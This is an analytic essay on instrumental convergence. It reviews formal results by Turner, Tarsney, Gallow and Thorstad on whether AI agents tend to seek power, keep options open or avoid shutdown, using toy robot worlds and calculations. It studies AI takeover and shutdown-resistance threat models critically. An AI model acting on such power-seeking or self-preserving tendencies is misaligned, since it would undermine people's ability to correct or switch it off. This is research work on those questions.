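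### From seeking control to taking it from people

What worries people is the prospect of AI systems taking power away from them. Someone who accepts line 3 still needs at least four more premises to get there:

- the system meets the expansion definition;
- it seeks control strongly enough to pay what control costs;
- the control it seeks is over things people care about;
- its gain is people's loss.

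A warehouse robot that keeps to the wide aisles has more routes open to it than one that squeezes through narrow gaps. If its programmers only told it to stay well clear of the shelves, its extra control is a side effect of that instruction. The robot doesn't choose the wide aisles in order to have more routes, so it doesn't meet the definition.

To see how much the strength of the motive matters, suppose that a delivery robot gives every plan a score:

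$$\text{delivery points}+\lambda\times\text{bits of control}$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much weight the robot gives to control. Suppose that by making a detour to fetch a master key, the robot would lose 3 delivery points and gain 2 bits of control. It will make the detour only if $\lambda$ is above 1.5. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, it won't give up more than 0.02 points for the key. Such a robot meets the definition because it still acts in order to increase its control when it has to give up almost nothing, but it poses little threat. We could tighten the definition so that only systems that value control above everything else are agents. Then we would hardly need a separate premise about how strongly agents value control, but it would be much harder to show that any real system is an agent.

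Bits measure how many outcomes a system can choose between, not how much those outcomes matter. A machine that can turn each of 20 lamps on or off has over a million combinations to choose from, which is 20 bits of control. A machine that can only turn a city's electricity on or off has 1 bit. Given the choice, a system that only maximised bits would take control of the lamps rather than the city's electricity.

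Finally, suppose a household robot has a copy made of the key to a locked study. The robot can now enter the study, and the owner still can too. If the robot had taken the only key, the owner would have been shut out. Gallow likewise points out that, if power means the ability to pursue one's own ends, we have no reason to assume that a machine's power and humanity's are zero-sum, meaning that one side can gain only what the other loses. That assumption is more plausible for physical resources, which were prominent in Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments, because two parties can't both use the same land or burn the same fuel.

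If all four premises are true, a system will try to take power from people, but it might fail. Tarsney therefore includes superhuman capabilities among the assumptions behind the worry. Another assumption is that it is difficult to be very confident, before releasing a system, that training has removed an unwanted tendency. People who expect a catastrophe may have different events in mind. The loss of human power might itself be the catastrophe. The system might instead use its power to pursue a final goal that is disastrous for us, or it might kill or enslave people in the course of gaining power.

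Carlsmith's own argument does not rely on a definition to fill these gaps. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets it out as six claims about the period up to 2070: it will become possible and affordable to build powerful agentic systems; there will be strong incentives to build them; aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy; some misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways; this will grow until humanity has lost all its power; and that will be an existential catastrophe. Line 3 is about every agent rather than "some" systems, but it could replace only the fourth claim, and only for systems already shown to be agents in the required sense.

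### Definitions of power

The word "power" raises the same problem as the word "agent". Tarsney quotes the remark that power is useful "almost by definition". Carlsmith infers from this remark that a system pursuing problematic objectives will generally have incentives, other things equal, to gain and keep power. How much this inference proves depends on how we define power.

If power is the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, it is bound to be useful, but only in the way that Gallow's free birthday candles are. This definition also makes power relative to an agent's ends. For a machine that counts sand, power might be a good sieve and permission to land on the beach. If we don't know a system's ends, we don't know what would count as power for it, so we can't watch for signs that it is gaining power.

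Other writers define power as having more options. We can often recognize this kind of power without knowing what a system wants, but it is no longer certain to be useful. As Gallow notes, a longer menu takes more effort to choose from, which is why people sometimes prefer a short list that somebody has picked out for them. People with more options than others may also attract resentment and competition. (Gallow does prove that randomly chosen desires favour, to some extent, acts that leave more choices for later, but distinguishes this from seeking power in any ordinary sense.)

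It is therefore easy to start an argument with one definition of power and mistakenly finish with the other. We might decide that power must be useful because we are thinking of the ability to get what one wants, and then conclude that machines will collect options, money or weapons. Tarsney has proposed formal definitions meant to do better, though they often can't rank two options without information about the agent's final goals.

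Even if power would be useful to a system, the system might not try to get it. Gallow separates what would be valuable to have from what it is rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve many things, but Gallow is very unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because trying would take too much time and would probably fail. The common claim that an AI system "will be incentivised" to gain power can mean either that power would be valuable to it or that pursuing power would be rational for it. People tend to argue that power would be valuable to the system and then draw conclusions about what the system will do.

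One reply is that acquiring power would have much smaller drawbacks for a superintelligence than for us. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes the drawbacks are small is assuming something about the agent's desires. Given Bostrom's warning that a machine might want almost anything, we shouldn't make such assumptions without evidence. This answer seems only partly right, because greater ability would usually reduce the time a project takes and the risk of failure, and most agents with something to achieve would care about both. But a very able system might achieve its goal so easily that it had little need for extra power.

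Thorstad calls the two claims in Bostrom's thesis Goal Realization, which is about what is useful, and Goal Pursuit, which is about what agents are likely to pursue. Thorstad then adds a stronger claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue these useful things so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose its power.

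Agents usually have several goals and won't sacrifice all the others to one of them. Thorstad is glad to receive a salary, because money helps with many goals, but would not rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Very few people try to control the whole world, and Thorstad thinks this is partly because most of us find the prospect unappealing.

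The expansion definition directly implies Goal Pursuit, at least for control, without relying on Goal Realization. It proves no more than that, because a system content with the equivalent of a salary would still be an agent.

The bank example depends on scruples that a machine might not have. Thorstad suggests two ways a machine's values could go wrong badly enough to make it willing to disempower humanity. It might see much less harm in doing so than it should, or value something else so highly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh that harm. A smaller fault, such as caring slightly too much about whether people drink green tea, would not be enough.

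Thorstad argues that such large errors are less likely than people suppose, and supports this with a conversation with GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. Thorstad asked it to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider infecting all living humans with tumours to speed up the research. The model refused on moral grounds. The exchange is good evidence that the model could identify the right answer, but much weaker evidence of what a system would do if it had a laboratory and nobody was asking it about ethics.

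### The case for definitions: fitness in biology

A claim can be true by definition, or nearly so, and still have a place in a successful science. The best-known example is "the survival of the fittest", a phrase Herbert Spencer introduced in 1864. Biologists have often defined fitness by reproduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* quotes C. H. Waddington, who wrote in 1968 that the fittest individuals are those "most effective in leaving gametes to the next generation". That definition already implies that the fittest leave the most descendants, so opponents of Darwin's theory have long complained that the theory is empty. The philosopher Karl Popper at first called it unfalsifiable pseudoscience, but later accepted it as a respectable but untestable organizing principle.

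In the late 1970s Robert Brandon, and then Susan Mills and John Beatty, proposed that fitness is a propensity. According to Pence and Ramsey, two philosophers who later developed the idea, the problem was that fitness can't explain what actually happens to organisms if we define it by what actually happens. A propensity can exist without being realized. Sugar is soluble even if it stays in the jar, and a healthy animal can have a strong propensity to leave offspring and still be killed by a falling tree before it leaves any. On an early version of the definition, one organism is fitter than another in a given environment if it has a better than even chance of leaving more offspring.

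*Fitness as a Function* objects that a propensity to dissolve hardly explains why something dissolves and at best points to an explanation. Defenders of the proposal can accept much of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares fitness with magnetism, which is also a disposition and depends on the magnet's molecular properties. Calling something magnetic doesn't fully explain why iron filings move toward it, but it identifies a real property that physicists can investigate.

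Fitness was also hard to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Brandon's example of two organisms, one that has 2 offspring every year and another that has 1 in odd years and 3 in even years. Both average 2 a year. If their descendants follow the same pattern and each individual breeds only once, then after four years the steady line has $2\times2\times2\times2=16$ members and the variable line has $1\times3\times1\times3=9$. The average number of offspring is therefore a poor measure of fitness, and philosophers had to revise the definition to allow for variation.

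The biologist Leigh Van Valen defined fitness in a way similar to the expansion definition of agency. For Van Valen, a fitter community is one that controls more energy, and natural selection favours expansion. This usefully covers communities of several species, which don't reproduce as a unit. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it has trouble explaining why living things come to use energy more efficiently. Biologists and philosophers could judge these definitions because they already had many cases that a good definition needed to fit.

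The principle that fitter organisms will probably have more descendants may be true by definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which this is not a problem, because each model of natural selection defines a kind of system and biologists find out which populations fit each definition. It is an empirical fact that a particular population fits a definition, and a more surprising fact that many otherwise different species fit a small number of similar definitions. The philosopher Elliott Sober holds that the principle can be a necessary truth and still help to explain what happens in evolution.

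We can treat the expansion definition in the same way. An agent would be a system with a propensity to increase its control, whether or not it ever had the chance. Line 3 would still be true by definition, and researchers would look for systems that fit. If they found that language models, game-playing programs and business firms all had this propensity, and gave up other things for control at similar rates, that would be an important discovery that the definition had helped them make.

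So far, however, line 3 of the argument is not accompanied by any claims that could have been false. The definition of fitness was useful largely because Darwin's theory also includes such claims, for example that organisms vary and that their offspring inherit the differences.

Biologists also need evidence of fitness other than the number of offspring. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers estimate from earlier generations that two populations will produce offspring in a ratio of 7 to 3, but the ratio in the next generation is 5 to 5. The estimate may have been wrong, or this generation may have been a fluke. Earlier counts can't show which, because they may have been flukes too, so the researchers have to look at how well the organisms cope with their environment. Similarly, if a machine gained control last month and gained none this month, we would need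 evidence of agency other than gains in control to tell whether it had been an agent all along.

### Why build an agent of this kind?

Philosophers have drawn conclusions from the definition of agency before, and some of these are much more reassuring than line 3. In Sharadin's summary, Christine Korsgaard argues that all rational agents have a reason to value their own capacity for having goals, whatever the goals are, and concludes from this that a commitment to morality is part of being an agent. If that were right, a machine would need such a commitment to be an agent. Korsgaard's view is a form of constitutivism, which holds that certain norms bind us simply because we are agents.

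The best-known objection to constitutivism comes from Enoch's *Agency, shmagency* (2006). Enoch imagines someone who accepts everything a constitutivist says about agents and replies, "But why should I be an agent?" This person is happy to be a "shmagent", which is very similar to an agent but lacks the aim that defines one.

Silverstein (2015) explains the objection in *The Shmagency Question* using Enoch's comparison to chess. You aren't playing chess unless you are trying to checkmate your opponent, and that aim determines which move is correct. But if the building is about to collapse, you should leave, even if the correct move is to advance your rook. The rules of chess give you a reason to make a move only if you have a reason to play. In Enoch's view, constitutivists likewise prove only that if you have a reason to be an agent, you have a reason to do as agents do.

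Enoch was writing about what people ought to do, but his objection still applies to line 3's claim about what machines will do, because that claim is also conditional. If a machine is an agent under the expansion definition, it will seek control, but that gives nobody a reason to build one. A shmagent here would be a machine that learns, plans and carries out long tasks but doesn't act to increase its control. Customers who want their flights booked have no obvious reason to prefer an agent to a shmagent.

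Constitutivists have replied to Enoch, but their replies don't help much with machines. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, argues that agency is unlike chess because we can't step outside it to ask whether to take part. Anyone who asks for a reason to be an agent is already reasoning about what to do, which only agents do. Silverstein thinks "inescapable" is the wrong word, since we escape agency whenever we fall asleep, but agrees that questions about our reasons make sense only from an agent's point of view. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* argues that agency could give agents reasons to act even if nobody had a reason to be an agent.

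An engineer deciding what to build is in a different position from Enoch's sceptic, because the engineer is already an agent and is asking about the thing to be built. Ferrero accepts that agency is "ontologically optional", meaning that things entirely indifferent to it can exist. It may be impossible to argue sensibly with a shmagent about whether it should become an agent, but that doesn't prevent an engineer from building one.

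A better answer to the question about builders would describe their goals and methods. Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect systems that plan and understand their situation. The reason he gives the most weight is that such systems would be very useful. Training them may also be the easiest way to automate many tasks with current techniques. Finally, planning may emerge unintentionally in a system optimized for something else, such as predicting text, and its designers may be unable to tell. This last possibility is the biggest problem for anyone who hopes to avoid trouble by building shmagents, because it doesn't depend on what the builders choose.

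But these are all reasons to expect systems that plan to achieve objectives, so they support the steering definition. Such a system will also act to increase its control if the best plan for its objective includes doing so. We therefore need to know for how many objectives the best plan includes increasing control, which is a question about agents' utility functions and environments.

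## What the theorems about power-seeking show for agents with utility functions

The utility-based account defines an agent without mentioning control, and an agent's utility function can favour any outcome, even being stuck in a cupboard. If such agents tend to seek power, that doesn't follow from the meaning of "agent", so it has to be proved. The existing proofs establish how many of an agent's possible goals would lead it to choose the option with more power.

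We can work this out directly for the cleaning robot in the hall. If each of the three rooms is equally likely to have the highest reward, a third of robots will lock themselves in the cupboard, and the other two-thirds will keep every room within reach. For larger environments, we need a general measure of power and a way to count goals.

### Power as average success

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, treat power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Imagine that many agents start in the same state, each with a different reward function, and that each follows the best plan for its own rewards. The POWER of that state is a measure of how well they do on average:

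$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

- $s$ is the state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor.
- $\mathcal D$ is a probability distribution over reward functions, which play the part of goals. $\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}$ is the average over them.
- $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the discounted sum of rewards that the best plan earns from $s$ when the reward function is $R$.
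- $R(s)$ is the reward for being in $s$ now. The formula subtracts it because the agent is already there and can't do anything about it.
- $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ turns the sum into an average reward per step. The cleaning robot's best plan from the hall was worth 9 when $\gamma$ was 0.9, and $9\times0.1/0.9=1$, which is the reward it collects in each later step.

Suppose the reward for each end state in the three-door world is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, independently of the others, and the robot is fully patient, meaning that $\gamma$ is so close to 1 that only its end state matters. If it goes through the shutdown door, it can collect only the reward for being off, which averages 1/2. If it goes through the left door, it can take the larger of two rewards, which averages 2/3. In general, the largest of $k$ such rewards averages $k/(k+1)$.

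| Door | End states behind it | POWER behind it | Share of goals for which it is the best door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 1 | 1/2 | 1/7 |
| Left | 2 | 2/3 | 2/7 |
| Right | 4 | 4/5 | 4/7 |

Before choosing a door, the robot can reach all seven end states and has a POWER of 7/8, so going through any door lowers its POWER. Turner and colleagues define power-seeking by comparing actions, so that one action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. Going right therefore counts as seeking power in this world, even though the robot's POWER falls.

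Under the expansion definition, every agent here goes through the right door. Under the utility-based account, a robot goes to the end state it values most, which is behind the right door for four goals in seven. For one goal in seven, its best option is to switch itself off. A robot that always went right, whatever its goal, would get an average utility of 4/5, compared with 7/8 if it followed its goal.

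The shares in the last column hold whenever each end state is equally likely to be the favourite, even if rewards aren't uniform. The POWER figures depend on the distribution $\mathcal D$, and a different distribution can reverse their order. If the only goal we consider gives a reward of 1 for being off and 0 for everything else, the off state has a POWER of 1 and the room behind the right door has a POWER of 0. By contrast, empowerment in the off state is 0 bits whatever the robot's goal is.

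POWER also assumes that the agent can find the best plan. Some choice of numbers will win next week's lottery, so any player could get rich by picking them, but we wouldn't normally say that every player has the power to win. Turner and colleagues use this example to introduce a variant of POWER that replaces the best possible plan with the best one the agent knows about. An agent can gain this second kind of power by learning, without moving.

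### What "most reward functions" means

POWER depends on which goals we consider, so a general claim about power needs a neutral way to consider all of them. Because there are infinitely many reward functions, we can't count the ones that favour each door. Turner and colleagues instead start with a single reward function and count the ways of reassigning its rewards to different states.

Suppose the seven end states have seven different rewards. There are 5,040 ways to assign these rewards to the end states. The highest reward is behind the right door in 2,880 of them, behind the left door in 1,440 and behind the shutdown door in 720. (The full definition also shuffles the rewards for the rooms the robot passes through, which makes no difference to a fully patient robot.)

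One option is better than another for "most" reward functions if, whichever reward function we start with, at least as many arrangements of its rewards strictly favour the first option as strictly favour the second. An even split therefore counts as "most". For example, if the rooms behind the three doors also have rewards and the robot cares only about its next step, each door is best for a third of goals. Going right is then better than going left for "most" reward functions, even though neither door has an advantage.

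Two of the main theorems use this way of counting:

- States with more options have more POWER. If the paths an agent could follow from state A include a copy of all those it could follow from state B, then A has at least as much POWER as B for most reward functions.
- Keeping options open tends to be optimal. Suppose the paths open to an agent after one action include a copy of all those open to it after another, and the agent has no other way to get to the places where these paths lead. Then the action with more paths is optimal for at least as many arrangements of the rewards.

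One set of paths contains a "copy" of another if we can turn the second set into part of the first by swapping pairs of states. In the three-door world, we can swap the room behind the left door with the one behind the right door, and the two end states on the left with any two of the four on the right. Everything a robot could do after going left then matches something it could do after going right.

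The same swap explains why the theorems are true. If an arrangement makes a fully patient robot prefer left to right, the best reward on the left beats all four on the right. Swapping the two left rewards with two of the right ones moves that best reward to the right, so the robot then prefers right. Different arrangements that favour left turn into different arrangements that favour right, so at least as many favour right as left. The swap also doesn't produce every arrangement that favours right. For example, it never produces those with the best reward in one of the two right end states that we didn't swap.

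Environments rarely contain such exact copies, so Turner and colleagues also prove a result with a looser condition, for agents that care only about their long-run average reward. This result depends only on where an agent could end up, not on how it gets there. It implies that if an agent could stay forever in any of several states, then for any one of those states, most reward functions will lead the agent to end up somewhere else.

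The video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze, illustrates the theorems. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends in a single state that never changes, whereas a player who survives can reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghosts, even though most of these functions look nothing like the game's real score. Writers who expect AI systems to resist shutdown rely on the same reasoning.

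### The correction of 2019

The first version of this work, from 2019, made the broader claim that optimal agents tend to seek power in general. AI safety researchers Rohin Shah, now a co-author of the paper, and Vanessa Kosoy objected that Turner had misinterpreted one of the theorems. Turner agreed in a forum post, *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* (2019), which describes one of the stated links between power and convergence as "a bit tautological".

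A state's POWER is the sum of contributions from the paths open to an agent, and the theorem relates each path's contribution to the chance that the path is optimal. In the first room of the three-door world, the right door is best for 4/7 of goals, and robots with those goals collect 7/8 on average. The right door therefore contributes $4/7\times7/8=1/2$ to the room's POWER. The shutdown door contributes $1/7\times7/8=1/8$. So the right door contributes four times as much POWER as the shutdown door and is optimal four times as often.

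The theorem can't be used to predict what agents will do, although this result looks like evidence that they seek power. Calculating the two contributions requires knowing how often each door is optimal, and anyone who knows that already knows what agents will do.

The post also gives a counterexample to the broader claim, based on a story suggested by Shah. A school-leaver can go to college, which leads to two careers, or to trade school, which leads to a third. College is still possible after trade school, so trade school leaves all three careers open. If the rewards for the careers are random and uniform, a patient school-leaver's POWER is 3/4 after choosing trade school and 2/3 after choosing college. But college is the quickest way into two of the three careers, so two-thirds of school-leavers will go straight there, even though this gives them less power.

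Turner and colleagues include an environment with the same structure and figures in the current paper to answer readers who suspect that optimal agents seek POWER by definition. The suspicion is reasonable because POWER is the average value that optimal agents can get, but an option can have a higher average across goals even when most goals favour another option. Trade school greatly helps the third of school-leavers who want the third career, and it is only a small detour for the patient ones who want either of the others. It therefore has the higher average even though most school-leavers would rather skip it.

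The current theorems avoid the circularity because their conditions concern only the layout of the environment. We can check whether one set of paths contains a copy of another without knowing what is optimal. If it does, the larger set tends to give more POWER and tends to be the better choice, and neither conclusion depends on the other. The result about better choices doesn't cover the school-leaver, who can get to college by either route. The claim is now only that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions favour keeping more options open.

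### Power as a range of lotteries

The theorems so far apply to agents that add up discounted rewards. Tarsney allows any utility function over final outcomes, and the agent faces a decision tree, which is a series of choices and chance events that ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. The agent has more power at a point in the tree if its later choices can bring about a wider range of lotteries over those outcomes.

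Tarsney then supposes that we know almost nothing about the agent's goals. Its utility function is drawn at random from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, leaves every utility function possible and gives complete indifference a probability of zero. Tarsney asks how likely such an agent is to choose a more powerful situation, A, over a less powerful one, B. The answer depends on what makes A's range of lotteries "wider".

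| Relation | When A gives more power than B | Chance that a random agent chooses A |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B offers, and more | Over 1/2 |
| Interiority | A offers every lottery that B offers, and every slight variation on each of them | 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | A offers every lottery that B offers, and more, once we relabel the outcomes | At least 1/2 |

The inclusion result holds because extra lotteries can't make an agent's best option worse, and for some goals they make it better. Interiority gives a stronger result. Every agent that isn't completely indifferent will prefer A, because A offers a slight variation on the lottery it likes best in B, with a little probability moved from a worse outcome to a better one. More money or computing power might have roughly this effect if it made an agent slightly more likely to succeed at anything it tried.

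With permuted inclusion, the extra lotteries may not attract anybody new. In Tarsney's example, an agent can go up and face a lottery that gives three outcomes with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Or it can go down and choose between two lotteries, one with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. If we swap the labels of the first two outcomes, going down offers everything that going up does, plus one more lottery. But that extra lottery appeals only to agents who prefer the second outcome to the first, and they would have gone down anyway. A random agent is equally likely to go either way. (Tarsney also defines a fourth relation, which combines relabelling with interiority, and proves that it makes the more powerful choice strictly more likely.)

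Of these relations, only permuted inclusion ranks the rooms behind the three doors. The right door leads to four end states and the left door to two different ones, so the two rooms have no lotteries in common, and inclusion and interiority can't compare them. If we relabel the two end states on the left as two of those on the right, the right room offers everything the left room does and more. Both rooms outrank the one behind the shutdown door in the same way. In general, this guarantees only that a random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful room as the less powerful one. In this simple world we can calculate the exact shares, and the more powerful room gets the larger share.

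Tarsney argues that an agent usually has more power, in the sense of inclusion, if it survives than if it dies. The argument relies on the assumption that a surviving agent could do nothing and so get the same future as if it had died. This assumption is false in the three-door world, where a robot that goes right can never reach the end state in which it is off. It gives up that option in return for four others.

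These results are easy to prove, and Gallow has complained that definitions of power which make it obviously useful are uninteresting. Tarsney replies that the results are elementary but not tautologies, except perhaps in the sense that all mathematics is tautological. They also imply that agents will sometimes risk losing utility to gain power. Suppose an agent expects a utility of 0.6 if it stays as it is, 0.7 if it gains power, and 0 if it tries to gain power and fails. It will try if the risk of failure is less than one in seven. Tarsney adds that the results cover several of the means on Bostrom's and Omohundro's lists. For example, free information can only widen an agent's range of lotteries, because an agent that has it can still act as if it didn't.

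This reply seems fair, since Gallow was discussing power to achieve the ends an agent actually has, and Tarsney's relations don't mention the agent's ends. But it is still a very small step from "this agent can do everything that one can, and more" to "this agent is at least as well off". It is harder to find real choices to which the relations apply. As Tarsney acknowledges, nearly every real action closes off some possibilities that another would leave open, so inclusion and interiority will rarely if ever rank an agent's actual options.

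### Why no measure of power ranks everything

A more useful measure would rank every pair of situations so that random agents were always at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked one. Tarsney proves that no such measure exists unless we assume more about the agents' goals.

The proof uses a choice between two kinds of influence. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. A veto lets the agent rule out one of them, which leaves each of the other nine with a probability of 1/9. A boost lets the agent raise the probability of one outcome to 3/12, which leaves each of the others with a probability of 1/12.

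An agent that is easy to please might give nine of the outcomes a utility of 1 and the other 0. Its expected utility is 1 with the veto, which it can use to rule out the bad outcome, and 11/12 with the boost. An agent that is hard to please might give one outcome a utility of 1 and the other nine 0. Its expected utility is 1/9 with the veto and 1/4 with the boost. So nearly all agents will choose the veto if nearly all are easy to please, and the boost if nearly all are hard to please. In either population, each outcome can be liked by the same number of agents, so assuming that an agent is equally likely to like any of the outcomes isn't enough to predict which kind of influence it will prefer.

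This is also a problem for empowerment, which assigns every situation a number of bits. The veto provides about 0.15 bits of control and the boost about 0.13, so an agent that maximized empowerment would choose the veto. But nearly all agents that are hard to please would choose the boost. If the expansion definition measures control in bits, an agent that seeks control can choose an option that most utility maximizers in some population would reject.

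Tarsney concludes that a notion of power derived from conceptual analysis alone will either fail to rank some options or fail to predict what agents choose. POWER can rank every pair of states, but only because we first specify a distribution of goals. It ranks the veto higher if nearly all agents in that distribution are easy to please, and the boost higher if nearly all are hard to please.

Prediction becomes easier when an agent could gain nearly all the power there is. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power has access to every lottery, so no agent, whether easy or hard to please, could do better from any other position. Nearly absolute power is almost as good, because expected utility changes only gradually as the available lotteries change. Tarsney therefore thinks the theorems will be more informative about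 AI systems with a good chance of gaining such power than about systems in a world like the present one, where nobody can hope for anything close to it.

Even then, whether an agent seeks more power depends partly on what it could get without it. Suppose the three-door world had a fourth door, leading to a room from which a robot could reach all seven end states, but this door jammed one time in fifty and left the robot with nothing. Every robot can already reach its favourite end state through one of the other doors, so none would risk the fourth.

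### Random desires and three small biases

Gallow also supposes that an agent's goals are random, but finds much less support for instrumental convergence. The agent, Sia, assigns each possible world a number that measures how well it would satisfy Sia's desires. Gallow assumes that these numbers all have the same expected value, that each is equally likely to fall a given distance above or below that value, and that the numbers are independent of each other.

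Gallow also describes each world in enough detail to include what Sia did, so two different acts never lead to the same world. This allows Sia to care about the acts themselves. For example, Sia may not want to stop calculating digits of pi to seize someone's resources, and the way we describe outcomes shouldn't rule that out.

Given these assumptions, when Sia makes a single choice between any two acts, it is equally likely to prefer either one, even if one is taking over a power station and the other is watering a plant. A bias can appear only when there are at least three acts, or when one choice leads to another.

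One bias is toward acts that leave less to chance. The expected utility of a gamble is an average over many possible outcomes, and the very good and very bad ones tend to cancel out. An act with a guaranteed outcome is more likely to be extremely good or extremely bad, and so more likely to be the best of three or more acts. Gallow proves this for desires that follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. In an example with three acts that leave different amounts to chance, Sia chooses them with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. Without any bias, each probability would be one in three.

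In many simple decisions, Sia is also biased toward keeping its present desires. Suppose it will later choose between prizes *a* and *b*, but can first change its desires so that it will certainly choose *a*. If it keeps its present desires, it can still get whichever prize it now prefers. Gallow shows that Sia is more than 50% likely to keep them, even if it also cares about which desires it has. There are three possible results: Sia keeps its desires and gets *a*, keeps them and gets *b*, or changes them and gets *a*. If each is equally likely to be its favourite, the probability that it keeps its desires is two in three.

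The remaining bias is toward choices that allow more choices later. Gallow imagines a game in which Sia is offered a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. If there are ten prizes, each equally likely to be Sia's favourite, there is a one in ten chance that it will take the first. Similarly, a robot in the three-door world has seven complete plans, four of which begin by going right, so Gallow's approach gives the same 4/7 as before.

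This last bias resembles power-seeking, but Gallow shows that it can lead an agent to risk its own survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that keeps it alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. Each time it survives, it gets the same choice again. Many plans begin with Russian roulette, but only one begins with the safe option. If Sia's desires are random, it is therefore much more likely to play. The possibility of more choices makes it more likely to play, even though playing could kill it and leave it with no choices at all.

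Gallow finds a bias toward preserving one's desires, but no general bias toward the other means on Bostrom's list: survival, better cognition, better technology and more resources. Sia may even be slightly less likely to improve its cognition than to choose an alternative, because it can't easily predict what it would do once it was cleverer, which leaves more to chance.

This seems to conflict with Tarsney's claim that information and better cognition widen an agent's range of lotteries, but Tarsney and Gallow describe outcomes differently. Tarsney assumes that an agent that gathers free information can still reach the same outcomes as before. Gallow counts reaching a result after gathering information as a different outcome from reaching it without the information, and Sia might prefer either. No act then offers everything that another does, so inclusion never applies. Gallow's description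 captures more of what an agent might care about, but it treats an aversion to learning the same way as an interest in what learning is for. Tarsney's assumption seems closer to the truth for most purposes that people would build a machine to serve.

Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely than the alternatives" with "likely". Someone asked to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to say either. In a single decision among $n$ acts, Sia chooses each with a probability of at least $1/2^{n-1}$, which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four, so no act is completely safe to ignore.

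### What the theorems assume and what they derive

None of these theorems assumes that agents want control. Each one combines a standard of rational choice with a way of counting goals and a description of the situation:

- Turner and colleagues assume that an agent acts optimally, that we count every rearrangement of the rewards equally, and that one set of options contains a copy of another. They derive that the larger set is optimal for at least as many rearrangements.
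- Tarsney assumes that an agent maximizes expected utility, that the probabilities of its goals treat all outcomes alike, and that one situation offers a wider range of lotteries. Depending on the kind of "wider", Tarsney derives that the agent is at least as likely to choose it, more likely to choose it, or almost certain to.
- Gallow assumes that an agent maximizes expected utility, that its desires for different worlds are independent, and that different acts lead to different worlds. Gallow derives an even chance between any two acts in a one-off decision, and the three biases.

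Unlike line 3 of the three-line argument, these conclusions are not analytic. Someone who understands the words "agent" and "power" could still expect most school-leavers to choose trade school, and would have to do the calculation to learn otherwise. But as with the expected utility theorem, no proof can settle whether the assumptions fit a particular machine.

Some theorems also assume a lot about the environment. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares proved an earlier result about agents that allocate resources. As Tarsney describes it, their model divides the world into regions and has fixed rules for how the resources an agent uses at one step produce more at the next. Such a model can show how an agent would use resources under those rules, but not whether real resources follow them. Results that count options also depend on how the environment is described. Thorstad points out that replacing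 the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states would reverse the result.

Turner and colleagues say explicitly that they haven't proved superintelligent machines would seek power. Trained systems are rarely optimal, and in most real tasks they can't observe the whole state of the world. They also note that designers try to choose good reward functions, so some arrangements of the rewards are more likely than others.

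Thorstad develops this last point with an example. Someone who sees an old lady at a crossing might value helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a person who thinks robbery mildly good and help terrible, but that doesn't mean the first person could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible acts makes most rearrangements favour a crime, without making a crime any more likely. Similarly, we can't tell how likely training is to produce a machine that favours avoiding shutdown just by counting the rearrangements that favour it.

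Suppose that in the three-door world, training makes being off ten times as likely to be a robot's favourite end state as any one of the other six. The robot then has a 10/16 chance, or about 63%, of going through the shutdown door and a 25% chance of going through the right door. The theorems still hold in this world, and the right door still leads to four end states. To predict which door such robots will choose, we would have to find out what training does to their goals.

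## How the description of states changes how much control an agent has

Applying the power-seeking theorems or the formula for empowerment requires a list of states. The three-door world came with one, but real environments don't, so someone has to make it. They must decide, for example, whether two arrangements of a kitchen that differ only in the position of a teaspoon count as one state or two. They must also decide how many steps ahead to look and what counts as part of the agent rather than the world. Until they make these choices, "reachable states" and "increasing control" have no fixed meaning.

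### Which differences count, and how far ahead

Suppose a robot arm can stop anywhere along a track one metre long. If we record its position to the nearest centimetre, it can reach about 100 states and has about 6.6 bits of control. If we record it to the nearest millimetre, it can reach about 1,000 states and has about 10 bits, although it is the same arm on the same track. With perfectly precise motors and exact measurements, the number of bits would have no upper limit. Real motors are noisy, which limits the number of bits because the arm cannot reliably stop at one position rather than another very close to it.

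Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, when they trained simulated robots to maximize an estimate of their empowerment. In one version of the method, which measured empowerment over all of a robot's many continuous variables, the robot learned tiny movements that scored highly but achieved nothing of interest. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) reports that states with high empowerment are good places to start a new task in worlds with separate, countable states, but that this does not hold in general when states vary continuously.

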